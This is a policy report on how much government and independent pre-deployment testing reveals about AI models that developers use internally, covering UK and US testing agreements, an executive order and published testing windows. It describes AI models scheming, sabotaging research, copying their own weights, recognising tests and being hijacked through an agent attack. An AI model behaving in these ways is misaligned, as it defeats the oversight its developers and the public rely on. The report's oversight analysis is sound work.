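# How much government and third-party pre-deployment testing reveals about internally used AI models

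## What is an internally used model, and why might a release test miss it?

An internally used AI model is one that its developer uses within the company to write code, run research experiments or supervise other models. The developer may release the same model to the public a few weeks later, or never. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) also includes released models when the company's own version has enhanced capabilities, expanded access or reduced safety filters.

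Companies and governments often call using a model inside the company "internal deployment", which is confusing because the "deployment" in "pre-deployment testing" usually means release. A model is released when anyone outside the company, even a small group of partners, can first use it for their own purposes. Access for testing does not count. A model can therefore do a company's work for weeks and still be "pre-deployment". Government institutes and independent evaluators test some of the leading models in that period. How much their results reveal about internally used models depends on which version they get and when.

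### From training run to release

A developer trains a model first on a large body of data and then, in post-training, on examples and tasks that turn it into a usable assistant. During training, engineers save copies called checkpoints or snapshots. One model name can cover many checkpoints, and two of them can behave quite differently. Some versions lack the usual refusals and filters. A "helpful-only" model, for instance, complies with any request, and researchers use it to find out what the model can do without those safeguards. The release candidate is the checkpoint the company intends to release, or one close to it.

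Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes in unusual detail how the model entered internal use. (A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to report its own tests and often summarize outside ones.) Anthropic had let staff use snapshots of earlier models as soon as tests run during training looked satisfactory. Mythos Preview showed enough capability in training that the company first kept the initial usable version out of agentic tools for 24 hours. These are tools, such as its coding agent Claude Code, in which a model takes many actions in a row on its own. During the block, staff ran about a dozen quick assessments, including one that replayed the model on a week of real prompts from the company's internal coding agents. They found no evidence of coherent misaligned goals, research leaders lifted the block, and internal use began on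 24 February 2026.

Anthropic kept training the model while staff used it, and changed the training several times because of what earlier versions had done. Those earlier versions account for nearly all of the few dozen significant incidents that Anthropic observed in internal use. The 24-hour check missed the most worrying behaviour. Anthropic says this happened because the check put too little pressure on the model in very long working sessions, because the worst actions are rare and take many transcripts to find, and because a small testing group cannot reproduce the variety of real internal work. An outside tester would presumably face the same obstacles and know less about the company's systems.

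Anthropic also gave the model to outside testers, including government organisations, who examined it for risks from cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, manipulation and loss of control. On 7 April, six weeks after internal use began, Anthropic announced that partner organisations which maintain important software could use the model for defensive security work, but that it would not release the model generally. Some external pilot users had tried earlier versions, so the release date is slightly unclear. Except where Anthropic notes otherwise, the evaluations in the card describe the final snapshot, not the version that staff started using in February.

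OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed a similar route in the summer of 2026, but was then released to the general public. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capability in the unreleased model, meaning the ability to find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI introduced alignment evaluations that could block internal use, followed by a period of restricted use, before staff could widely use Astra models as coding agents. OpenAI later wrote that the internal rollout came weeks before launch. The model launched on 3 September to a limited set of organisations, with ChatGPT subscribers and software developers to follow within days, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era,"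 OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported.

Developers now give different groups different levels of access to a model. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how the company at first limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers. Anthropic split one later model into two products. Fable 5, for general use, has extra safeguards in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and goes only to a few trusted partners. A model may have a public configuration, a partner configuration and whatever configurations staff use, all at the same time.

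Outside testing has usually come late on this path, between the release candidate and release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the UK government's testers at AISI, describes evaluators working under time pressure when release is imminent. AISI was considering whether to do most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models similar enough to the final one, but left open how similar they would have to be.

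A company can have a model long before releasing it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) noted in *AI Behind Closed Doors* that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. Delaney and colleagues think the gap has since shortened and cite three weeks for GPT-5, but they concede in a footnote that this is how long an outside evaluator had access, and that testing inside the company may have lasted longer.

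### Who tests, and what a test consists of

This report often refers to four organisations. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, is a government body that tests frontier models by voluntary arrangement with their developers. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department of Commerce, called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. METR is an independent research organisation that studies, among other things, the length and difficulty of tasks that models can complete on their own. Apollo Research, also independent, specialises in scheming, which it defines as an AI system covertly and strategically pursuing goals that its developers did not intend.

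In a typical test, the company keeps the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, on its own machines. It gives testers an interface through which their software sends text to the model and gets text back. AISI described four ways to use this access. Testers run large sets of questions and have another model grade the answers, after calibrating that grader against human experts. They connect the model to tools and set it multi-step tasks, such as finding a "flag" hidden in a target computer system. Specialists probe the model by hand, which is called red teaming. In uplift studies, testers compare people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. The lightest round of automated tests took one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and the most thorough rounds took several weeks.

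A model may refuse a task it can do, so AISI also asked for a helpful-only version and for permission to switch safeguards on and off, fine-tune the model (train it further on a narrow set of examples), and talk regularly with the company's engineers. Even with all this, it warned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone, and judged that the science was not developed enough to certify a system as safe.

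Testers may not finish testing even the public version. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI could not properly test whether the final configuration of GPT-5.5's safeguards worked, after OpenAI said it had fixed a problem. If a capable government tester can miss the final public configuration, it is even less likely to test the configurations that staff use.

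### How internal use differs from public use

Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, compare internal and external use on three dimensions: configuration, access and applications.

Configuration covers what the company builds around the model and what it lets the model access. The public version has trained refusals, content filters and limits on use. Inside the company, staff often work with helpful-only versions. The model can also have permissions there that no customer could give it: to read the company's private code, write to experimental code, start training runs and use other AI systems.

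Customers reach the model through a metered and logged interface, while an employee may be able to rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every conversation), loosen the guidelines on behaviour or connect new tools. Stix and colleagues add that other AI systems can also use an internal model, and could conceivably be its only users.

A developer may use an internal model for work that involves its secrets, such as designing experiments and writing code for the model's successor, or analysing detailed data on how millions of people behave. A customer's chatbot is kept separate from those secrets.

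Stix and colleagues acknowledged in April 2025 that they had no public evidence about the permissions of internal models and that part of their account was speculation. The system cards of 2026 have since confirmed some of it: both Mythos Preview and Astra worked inside their companies as coding agents. The cards also suggest that internal safeguards are not simply weaker. OpenAI monitors all internal work in which Astra uses tools, including the model's chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before it acts), and it based the monitoring it built for customers on this internal system. Such monitoring guards against the agent itself, while refusals mainly guard against harmful requests from outsiders. Attacking the refusals of the public version therefore reveals rather little about how well the internal one is protected.

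Timing is also a problem. Kwon and Casper point out that a company's own staff, unlike its customers, don't need stable versions, so engineers can keep retraining an internal system and connecting it to others. The tested system may have changed by the following week, and the connections make it hard to say where one system ends and another begins.

### Harm before release

Testing before release makes sense for products that mainly endanger their users. In January 2025, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* gave the examples of crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices. METR argued that the approach would also suit AI if most of the risk came from malicious customers or mass adoption. But a powerful model can endanger people before it is released, even if they never use it, and METR described three ways this could happen.

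Someone might steal the weights. This risk begins once the model exists and remains even if nobody uses the model or the company withdraws it from sale. Employees might secretly misuse the model for ideological or practical reasons. The model might also act on goals that nobody gave it, by sabotaging research, copying its own weights out of the company's control, or persuading or coercing people into helping it. METR thought this last danger could arise even during training.

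Internal use affects some of these routes more than others. Delaney and colleagues doubt that an internal model is easier for an outsider to steal than a public one, and think it may be harder. Theft is therefore a reason to secure weights early, though not a risk specific to internal use. The risks of misuse by insiders and unwanted action by the model, however, grow with the permissions and loosened safeguards described above.

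METR's claim that release testing "does nothing" about such harms is strongest for harm done before the test. A test at release could still change how a company uses the model afterwards, and METR called such testing likely necessary, though insufficient. It wanted companies to test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use, monitor that use, and disclose their policies for models the public has not seen. It also wanted stronger protection for whistleblowers.

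Three months later, an Apollo Research primer by Stix and colleagues took the argument further. They defined internal deployment as making a system available only to the organisation that developed it, and argued that companies would have growing reasons to keep their best systems internal. Such systems could automate the work of AI researchers, the scarcest labour in the business, and rivals could not learn from systems that were never released. Stix and colleagues worried most about a loop in which an internal system helps to build a more capable successor, which then does more of the research with less human oversight. A scheming system inside that loop could gather resources and influence over later models without anyone noticing. They also feared that a small group of people could accumulate power unnoticed.

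This was an argument about where incentives would lead with future, highly advanced systems, and there was little evidence of harm at the time. The proposed remedies included tests for scheming before internal use and a system card written at that stage, which the company would share with cleared staff and relevant government agencies.

More developers have since accepted the premise, particularly after the security incidents of 2026. OpenAI wrote in August of that year that the risks of internal development and testing grow as models become more capable. Its *Path to Astra* treated unauthorised action by the model as a danger in internal development as much as in external use.

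### Five things an outsider might learn

Kwon and Casper list what governments and the public cannot reliably determine about internal use. Slightly rearranged, their list has five items: whether a model exists, what it can do, how it tends to behave, what safeguards surround it, and how the company uses it. An outsider who knows one of these can rarely infer the next from it.

A public product's release shows outsiders that the model exists, but an internal model has no release to reveal it. A company that hands over a release candidate for testing reveals that model and need not mention any others. OpenAI voluntarily told the public about Astra on 7 August, almost four weeks before its release.

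A test through an interface measures capability best, provided that the testers can get past the refusals and their version matches the one in use. Behaviour, meaning what a model does when it has a choice, is harder to measure because it can change with the length of the task, the tools available and whether the model infers that it is being tested. Anthropic used signals inside Mythos Preview to estimate that the model privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of the transcripts from Anthropic's main set of behavioural tests. A tester who sees only the text returned through an interface could not have made that estimate.

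Testers can attack some safeguards from outside, such as refusals and filters. Other safeguards include limits on the model's permissions, monitoring, the security of its weights and the people with authority to stop it. To check these, an outsider needs documents, interviews or a look at the systems themselves. Embedded assessments, in which outsiders work inside the developer, are attractive for this reason.

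Internal use is the hardest part for outsiders to examine. It covers which jobs the model does, how many copies run at once, what permissions they have and how closely they are supervised. Testers can't learn this by prompting the model. Kwon and Casper observe that nuclear regulators keep inspectors on site with real-time access to monitoring data. By contrast, most of what outsiders know about the internal use of AI models is what companies have chosen to tell them.

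## What do the agreements with the UK and US governments let them test?

UK AISI and CAISI test unreleased models because the developers let them. Neither government appears to have published an agreement, so outsiders know the terms mainly from announcements, company posts and ministers' remarks. An American executive order of June 2026 is public, but the framework that officials then built on it is not. Almost all of this material describes tests prompted by an upcoming release. The public terms don't require a company to tell either government when its own staff start using a model.

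### From two American agreements to five

In August 2024 CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute, announced research and testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. A year later OpenAI described some of this work in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), reporting that CAISI had evaluated the company's models for capabilities in cyberattacks, chemistry and biology, and other areas relevant to national security.

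In July 2025 CAISI also tested a product, ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on a user's behalf. It used early access to learn how the system worked and later attacked the released version. It found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because other protections blocked their use. It then combined them with a hijacking attack, which tricks an agent into following someone else's instructions, and the combined attack worked about half the time. An attacker could have taken over the computers the agent had access to in that session and impersonated the user on websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The work helped customers, but OpenAI's post mentions no comparable test of the agents its own staff were running.

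On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies. The best public guide to the terms is the announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The agreements allow the government to evaluate models before and after their public release and to do other research with the companies. They cover capabilities and risks related to national security, which NIST does not list individually. Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the tests can take place in classified environments.

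NIST adds that developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed. Such a version may be closer than the product to what a company's researchers use internally. But CAISI may sometimes get only the version with full safeguards, and NIST does not explain who decides which version it gets.

NIST is even vaguer about what triggers testing. It defines timing only relative to a model's public release, without giving a number of days. It doesn't specify which models are covered or require companies to disclose that a model exists. It mentions "information-sharing" without specifying the information. A company could presumably give CAISI an internal model under these terms, and CAISI could presumably ask for one, but nothing in the announcement suggests that CAISI could insist.

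CAISI also renegotiated the older partnerships to match its instructions from the commerce secretary and the administration's AI Action Plan. NIST quotes neither the old terms nor the new ones, so outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic and OpenAI now owe the government more or less access than in 2024.

### What "more than 40 evaluations" proves

NIST says CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, "including on state-of-the-art models that remain unreleased". This is the strongest official evidence that US government testing reaches models the public has never seen.

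The figure of 40 doesn't show how many models CAISI tested before release. It counts evaluations, and CAISI may well have evaluated one model several times, for different risks or at different dates. It probably also includes assessments made after release, since the preceding sentence in the announcement mentions testing both before and after models become publicly available.

If the announcement's statement about unreleased models is accurate, CAISI had finished testing some leading models that the public still could not use that day. A test under these agreements therefore need not be the last step before a launch. The government may also know about models that nobody else outside the developers has heard of, which is useful even if it never publishes a result.

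CAISI may still have tested only release candidates. An unreleased model may be a week from launch, or it may be a release candidate whose developer later dropped the planned release. Partners may also already have access to it. This was true on 5 May of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which government organisations had tested. It isn't publicly known whether CAISI meant this model, but if it did, outside organisations were already using the "unreleased" model for their own security work.

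To show that CAISI tests internal-only systems, at least one of the unreleased models would have to be one that the developer had no plan to release at all. One or more may have been, but NIST names no models, developers or dates, so readers can't check. Even if a case were confirmed, we still wouldn't know which checkpoint CAISI received, whether staff were already using it, or for what purpose.

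CAISI could clear up much of this without revealing secrets, for example by publishing how many of the models it tested had a planned release date when testing began. But *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 8 November 2026) reported that the centre had stopped making its evaluations public, and that in August Congress had started asking why.

The same article suggests that CAISI may be able to do less in practice than its agreements allow. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It had no permanent director and had just been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that the administration could alter or mute findings to please the industry.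 Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

### The 30-day window in Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026, President Trump opened a second American channel for testing by signing Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 3 required the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the National Security Agency, or NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA) to set up a testing scheme within 60 days. The order gave NIST only a consulting role and does not mention CAISI.

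The departments had to develop a classified process for benchmarking the advanced cyber capabilities of AI models and set a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides whether a model is covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's assistant for science and technology, the director of CISA and others from the Department of War.

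They also had to design a voluntary framework with three options for developers. A developer could ask the government whether a model "under development" meets the designation. It could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release that model to "other trusted partners". It could also work with the government to choose those partners, who would get the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure. The order rules out any reading that would create a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models.

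Nobody signs up to the order itself, and the public does not know which developers use the framework. The 30 days are a maximum, so a developer that offers five would still be within the terms. An earlier draft had 90 days, as Tom's Hardware noted in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The order counts the days back from a model's release to partners, though press summaries tend to describe the access as coming before release to the public, as CBS News did in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The partner release is a slightly better reference date for anyone concerned with internal use, since a model may spend weeks with partners before its general launch. But the order doesn't define "other trusted partners", as Latham & Watkins point out in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and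 Frontier Model Framework*, so the date from which the days are counted is uncertain.

The order focuses on cyberattacks by people who have powerful AI. Most of its other provisions concern defending government networks, hospitals, banks and utilities against such attackers, and early access gives defenders time to prepare. Examining a model just before release makes sense if the danger comes from the people about to receive it. But a model could also sabotage research inside the company or help to train a successor that nobody fully understands. The order would cover such a model only if it were also very good at cyberattacks. Many strong coding models probably will be, but the benchmark would still measure how well a model can attack a system, not what it tends to do when an engineer leaves it running unattended.

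Outsiders can't find out where the threshold lies. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified benchmark with the public criteria in the EU's AI Act. One argument for secrecy is that a published set of attack tasks would help attackers and let developers train their models on the test. But secrecy also means that outsiders can't tell why the government hasn't publicly named a model. The model may have fallen below the threshold, the government may have designated it in secret, or the developer may never have asked.

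In *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists raises a different objection: the director of the NSA controls both the standard and the decision on whether a model meets it, and no outside party with the technical knowledge to catch a mistake checks the result. The federation proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors, while leaving the final decision with cleared agencies. It concedes that this would take more time and resources, but thinks the extra burden is manageable because these centres already work for the Department of Defense and have secure facilities. It also wants published criteria for who can be a trusted partner. These changes would make the designation more credible, but they would not bring in models that developers keep to themselves.

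### Does a model with no release date ever start the clock?

The order envisages government access for up to 30 days before the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners. If the developer has no such plan, the access period has no start date. It seems a company could therefore use a very capable model internally for years without the period ever starting.

This seems to be the right reading of the access clause. The clause also works poorly for models that the developer does release. Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, and partners received it on 7 April. If the order had existed then, a full 30-day window before partners received the model would have opened on 8 March, 12 days after internal use began.

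The option to consult the government isn't tied to release. A developer may ask about any model under development, including one it never intends to share. Because the threshold is classified, a developer can't determine alone whether its model meets it, and Latham & Watkins advise companies with strong cyber models to expect to consult the government. To answer, officials would presumably have to run their benchmark on the model or see the company's own results. Either way, the order would let the government learn that an internal model exists and something about what it can do, possibly months before any launch.

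This option's practical value is doubtful. The developer has to start the conversation, and a developer with no planned release has little reason to. Under the order, a designation matters mainly because it leads to early access and the joint choice of partners, and neither applies to a model that is only used internally. The phrase "under development" is also slightly awkward for a model that has finished training and is now used to write the company's code. Engineers often keep training models during internal use, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so many internal models would still qualify, but one that is no longer being trained might not.

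The finished framework might answer some of these questions, but it was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Officials had until 1 August to design it, and on 3 August the White House said they had finished. The White House did not release the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using the framework (Wang 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It also would not say who had seen the framework (Constantin 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

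There is no sign that the White House has published it since. The Federation of American Scientists still found no public definition of a covered frontier model and no criteria for trusted partners when it made its proposals on 9 October. Only the participants know what the final version contains. It could include a rule on internal models that the order lacks, or a much narrower consultation procedure.

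### The British arrangements

UK AISI has tested more openly than CAISI in some respects, but even less is public about its arrangements with developers. There seems to be no published text or list of signatories. OpenAI describes its agreement with the institute as voluntary. In September 2026 the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, referred to "long-standing arrangements" to test models from major developers, but did not name the companies. UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) explain in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*.

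Asked in a parliamentary question in July 2025 whether the government would give the institute statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark announced no change. She wrote that most AI systems should be regulated "at the point of use" by the existing expert regulators (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That approach suits a diagnostic tool bought by a hospital, but it gives regulators little leverage over a model used only by the American company that built it.

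Ministers have made strong claims about the voluntary approach. On 20 May 2026, one told Parliament that UK AISI was among the only labs in the world that had engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed models (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*). On 16 June, another told the House of Lords that very few bodies besides the institute had been able to examine Mythos and Fable before release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Engaging with every company is a much weaker claim than testing every model. Both remarks also concern models headed for release, and neither minister mentioned models that companies keep for themselves.

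OpenAI has given the most detailed public account of the access UK AISI can be given. From May 2025 the institute tested the company's safeguards against biological misuse, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. OpenAI gave it helpful-only models, non-public prototypes of safeguards, and internal guidance on what counted as misuse. The testers could read the chain of thought of the models that monitor conversations for dangerous content. OpenAI also switched off particular protections on request, along with the system that bans suspicious accounts, so the testers could attack one component at a time.

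The two teams met about once a week. UK AISI would find a way past the safeguards, OpenAI would strengthen them, and UK AISI would try again. The institute wrote more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. By the end, it judged that OpenAI had strengthened the safeguards substantially. It also judged that developing a universal attack (one that works for almost any harmful request) took sophisticated techniques and set off many alarms.

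This work continued through two OpenAI launches, which matters for internal use because it shows that a voluntary arrangement can run outside the weeks before a release. Such an arrangement can also include versions and internal information that no customer gets. A company can give testers access to nearly anything it likes, and OpenAI gave the institute what it needed to attack the defences of OpenAI's products. The helpful-only models may resemble what some OpenAI staff used, but the purpose of the testing was to stop malicious customers, and the account doesn't describe how staff used models or what permissions the models had.

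There is no publicly stated limit on which risks UK AISI examines either. It examines biological misuse and cyberattacks, and in 2026 it wrote about "unsanctioned agent behaviour" by Mythos 5, which is closer to the worries about internal use. The institute can apparently test for more or less whatever a developer agrees to.

### Washington asks to go first

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, to approved partners on 1 September 2026, but UK AISI had not tested it. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed the pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. Similar American organisations had received access. British officials told the Financial Times that they feared a wider protectionist shift among American technology companies. In response, the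 Cabinet Office told ITPro that UK AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra the week before, ahead of its public release.

An explanation emerged on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior official said the aim was to secure American systems before partners received the models, and called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg.

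The request concerned the order of testing and was not itself a ban. UK AISI's pre-release test of Astra is consistent with the request if the Americans had already finished theirs. But when the period before release is only a few weeks long, the second tester may not have time to test the model before release. The timing also leaves some doubt about Mythos 5.1. According to Politico, Anthropic appears to have complied with the request, but the company declined to comment and has not confirmed why it left UK AISI out. At launch, it had said that the model was available only to certain American organisations and that it was working with the US government to extend access to domestic and international partners. The US government had already temporarily restricted foreign access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June.

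De Zoete gave the institute's account when he wrote to Liam Byrne, the MP who chairs the Commons' Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* quotes the letter. De Zoete wrote that Anthropic had made clear that "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". He added that UK AISI was in daily conversation with Anthropic and other companies, and confirmed the test of Astra.

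The reply shows that Anthropic did not single out the institute, but it does not explain who made the decision. It also groups a government safety tester with any foreign customer, although testing a model is different from using it for one's own work. If a developer or its government treats access for testing as a kind of release, British testers have no separate claim to that access.

Meanwhile, Parliament was having difficulty arranging to meet the testers. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, Byrne (2026) complained to de Zoete on 7 September that the committee's request for a meeting, made almost two months earlier, had not been confirmed until that week. The date offered fell in a recess, when members would be away. Byrne's letter does not mention Mythos 5.1, so de Zoete's remarks may answer a separate inquiry. Either way, members of Parliament depend on the institute to tell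 them what the companies have allowed it to see.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request and that American developers could again share models with UK AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately comment. In November Cavanaugh and Camilleri still described the institute's approach to pre-deployment access as having been under threat.

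Access resumed in at least one case. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli*, a Turkish report on the results. In 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50, the model solved a cyberattack exercise that the institute had expected to use for several months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre stressed that the tested OpenAI models lacked the public versions' barriers against cyberattacks, and OpenAI said that it had released the model with stricter safeguards. UK AISI published its findings about two weeks after the launch. The Turkish report does not make clear when the testing began or whether OpenAI's staff were already using the model by then.

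## How early do outside testers get a model, and for how long?

In the recent cases with published figures, outside testers had an unreleased model for between three working days and about three weeks. The developer's own staff may have been using it for much longer, but companies rarely publish when they started, so outsiders can't tell how late a test came. A test in the last week before release could come two months after staff started using the model, or only a week after.

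### Three dates and two measures

This section uses three dates. First internal use is when staff start using any version of the model for their own work. First outside access is when an outside tester first gets any version of it. The third date is the model's release.

The simplest measure is the gap in days between first internal use and first outside access. During that gap no outsider can have tested the model. The other measure is the gap as a share of the whole period before release:

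share = (first outside access − first internal use) ÷ (release − first internal use)

Suppose staff start using a model on 1 March, a tester gets it on 22 March and the company releases it on 29 March. The gap between staff and tester access is 21 days, or 75% of the 28 days between first staff use and release. If the company had released the model half a year after staff started using it, the same gap would be only about 12% of that period.

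The number of days before an outsider gets access matters more for harm inside the company, since a model can sabotage research or leak secrets on any of them. The share shows how much of the available time the developer let pass before bringing in outside testers. It can't be calculated for a model that the developer never releases, while the number of days can still be counted and keeps rising until an outsider gets access.

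Testers' reports usually give the length of the testing window but not the date internal use began. If the window runs up to release, a one-week window leaves outside testers without access for 50% of a two-week period of internal use before release, and for 83% of a six-week period.

Both measures make the developer look slightly better than it should, because testers need time to find anything. METR received its first checkpoint of GPT-5 on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, 22 days later.

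### Claude Mythos Preview, worked through

From first internal use on 24 February 2026 to the partner release on 7 April, the whole period was 42 days.

First outside access is harder to date. Anthropic says that METR and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tested the model before release. It also shared a pre-release snapshot with other outside partners, who examined the model's skill at AI research and cyberattacks. Its accounts of this work don't include dates, so on that evidence alone the gap could be anything from zero to just under 42 days.

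Assuming a length for the testing window narrows the range. If the tester had one week before release, access began on 31 March, after 35 days of internal use, and the share was 83%. If the tester had 20 business days, access began on 10 March, after 14 days of internal use, and the share was 33%. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, found that testers often get much less time.

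According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic gave UK AISI the Mythos preview in April. A minister later told the House of Lords that the institute had examined the model before release. If both statements are accurate and the institute had no earlier version, its access began between 1 and 6 April. That is at least 36 days after staff started using the model, so the institute would have missed at least about 86% of the period between then and release. This estimate is tentative because the article may mean only that the model was announced in April. It also covers only UK AISI, and METR or Epoch AI may have had the model sooner.

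The release date is uncertain too. If the external pilot users of earlier versions were doing their own work with the model, it was in effect released before 7 April. The period before release was then shorter, and any given gap is a larger share of it. Anthropic could settle most of this by publishing when the first outsider got access and which snapshot they received.

The bounds are looser for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was pausing some internal activities involving the model, so it was already using Astra in some form, though perhaps mainly for training and evaluation. OpenAI said in the same post that government agencies and safety organisations would test the model. If none of them had Astra yet, all outside testing before release took place in the 27 days up to 3 September. UK AISI had tested the model by about the end of August. Without a date for either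 the internal rollout or the first outside access, nobody can calculate the gap between them.

### How long the testing windows have been

There is more information about testing windows than about internal use, though much of it is scattered across system cards. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by the Substack author miclchen, collects the published durations. Claude Opus 4.6 did most of the research. Miclchen spot-checked and corrected it, and advises readers to check the originals. That advice seems sensible, because the list attributes a sentence about Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Stein et al." that appears word for word in the paper by Charnock and colleagues. Five of the eight rows below rely on this list, so their details are second-hand.

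The timing of access is harder to establish for the more recent models. METR (2026) reports that OpenAI gave it the final checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version, apparently OpenAI's term for a helpful-only model, but gives neither the dates nor the length of its access. OpenAI reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested several Astra checkpoints, but it doesn't date the tests either.

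| Model and release | Outside tester | Version | Length of access or testing | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | METR | Pre-release checkpoints, the first on 10 July | Three weeks of testing | miclchen |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 September 2025 | UK AISI | Early snapshot | From 22 September, a week or less | miclchen; Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.5, 24 November 2025 | UK AISI; CAISI | Not listed | 8 days from 13 November; one week | miclchen |
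| Claude Opus 4.6, 5 February 2026 | UK AISI; CAISI; Apollo Research | Two checkpoints for Apollo, others not listed | Three working days; one week; under 12 days | miclchen |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | Two pre-release checkpoints | 8 days, 2 to 9 April | miclchen |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 7 April 2026 (partners) | METR; Epoch AI; unnamed partners | Early snapshot for some tests | Not given | Anthropic |
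| GPT-5.6 Sol, 2026 | METR | Final checkpoint and "railfree" version | Not given | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra, 3 September 2026 | SecureBio | Pre-release checkpoints, one of them helpful-only | Not given | OpenAI |

GPT-5 has the longest known window in the table. If METR kept its access until release, it had the model for 28 days (20 business days), but miclchen could not establish whether it did. The other known windows are far shorter than the European code suggests, and shorter than the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 would allow the US government.

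Testing periods don't seem to have grown steadily longer. METR had access to o1-preview for six days in September 2024 and to a checkpoint of GPT-4.5 for seven days in early 2025. It then had about three weeks with GPT-5 and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. UK AISI later had three working days with Opus 4.6. This comparison includes only published durations, and undisclosed ones may have been longer or shorter.

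Outsiders sometimes saw older models much sooner. OpenAI began recruiting experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before launch. Staff reportedly had the model for six months before its release, so the experts may have had access almost as early as staff did, though they may not have received it as soon as they were recruited. With GPT-4o, expert testers used snapshots from early March 2024, roughly two and a half months before the launch in May. These testers were individual specialists probing the model by hand. An organisation running a large set of automated tests may learn more from three uninterrupted weeks than from a longer period of occasional access.

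The number of days can also mislead because the sources count different things. OpenAI's system card for o3 and o4-mini put METR's work at 15 days, while METR wrote of three weeks. In a 2025 Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI reported that the longest continuous access it gave an outside evaluator of o3 was over two weeks, choosing that answer instead of "over three weeks". CAISI's one-week window for Opus 4.5 included "at least 2–3 days" of red teaming, which may therefore have taken up less than half of the window.

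GPT-5.6 had a preview stage before it became generally available. OpenAI called the evaluation period before general availability its most extensive yet, but some of that testing may have come after release if customers could already use the preview for their own work.

### What a short window costs

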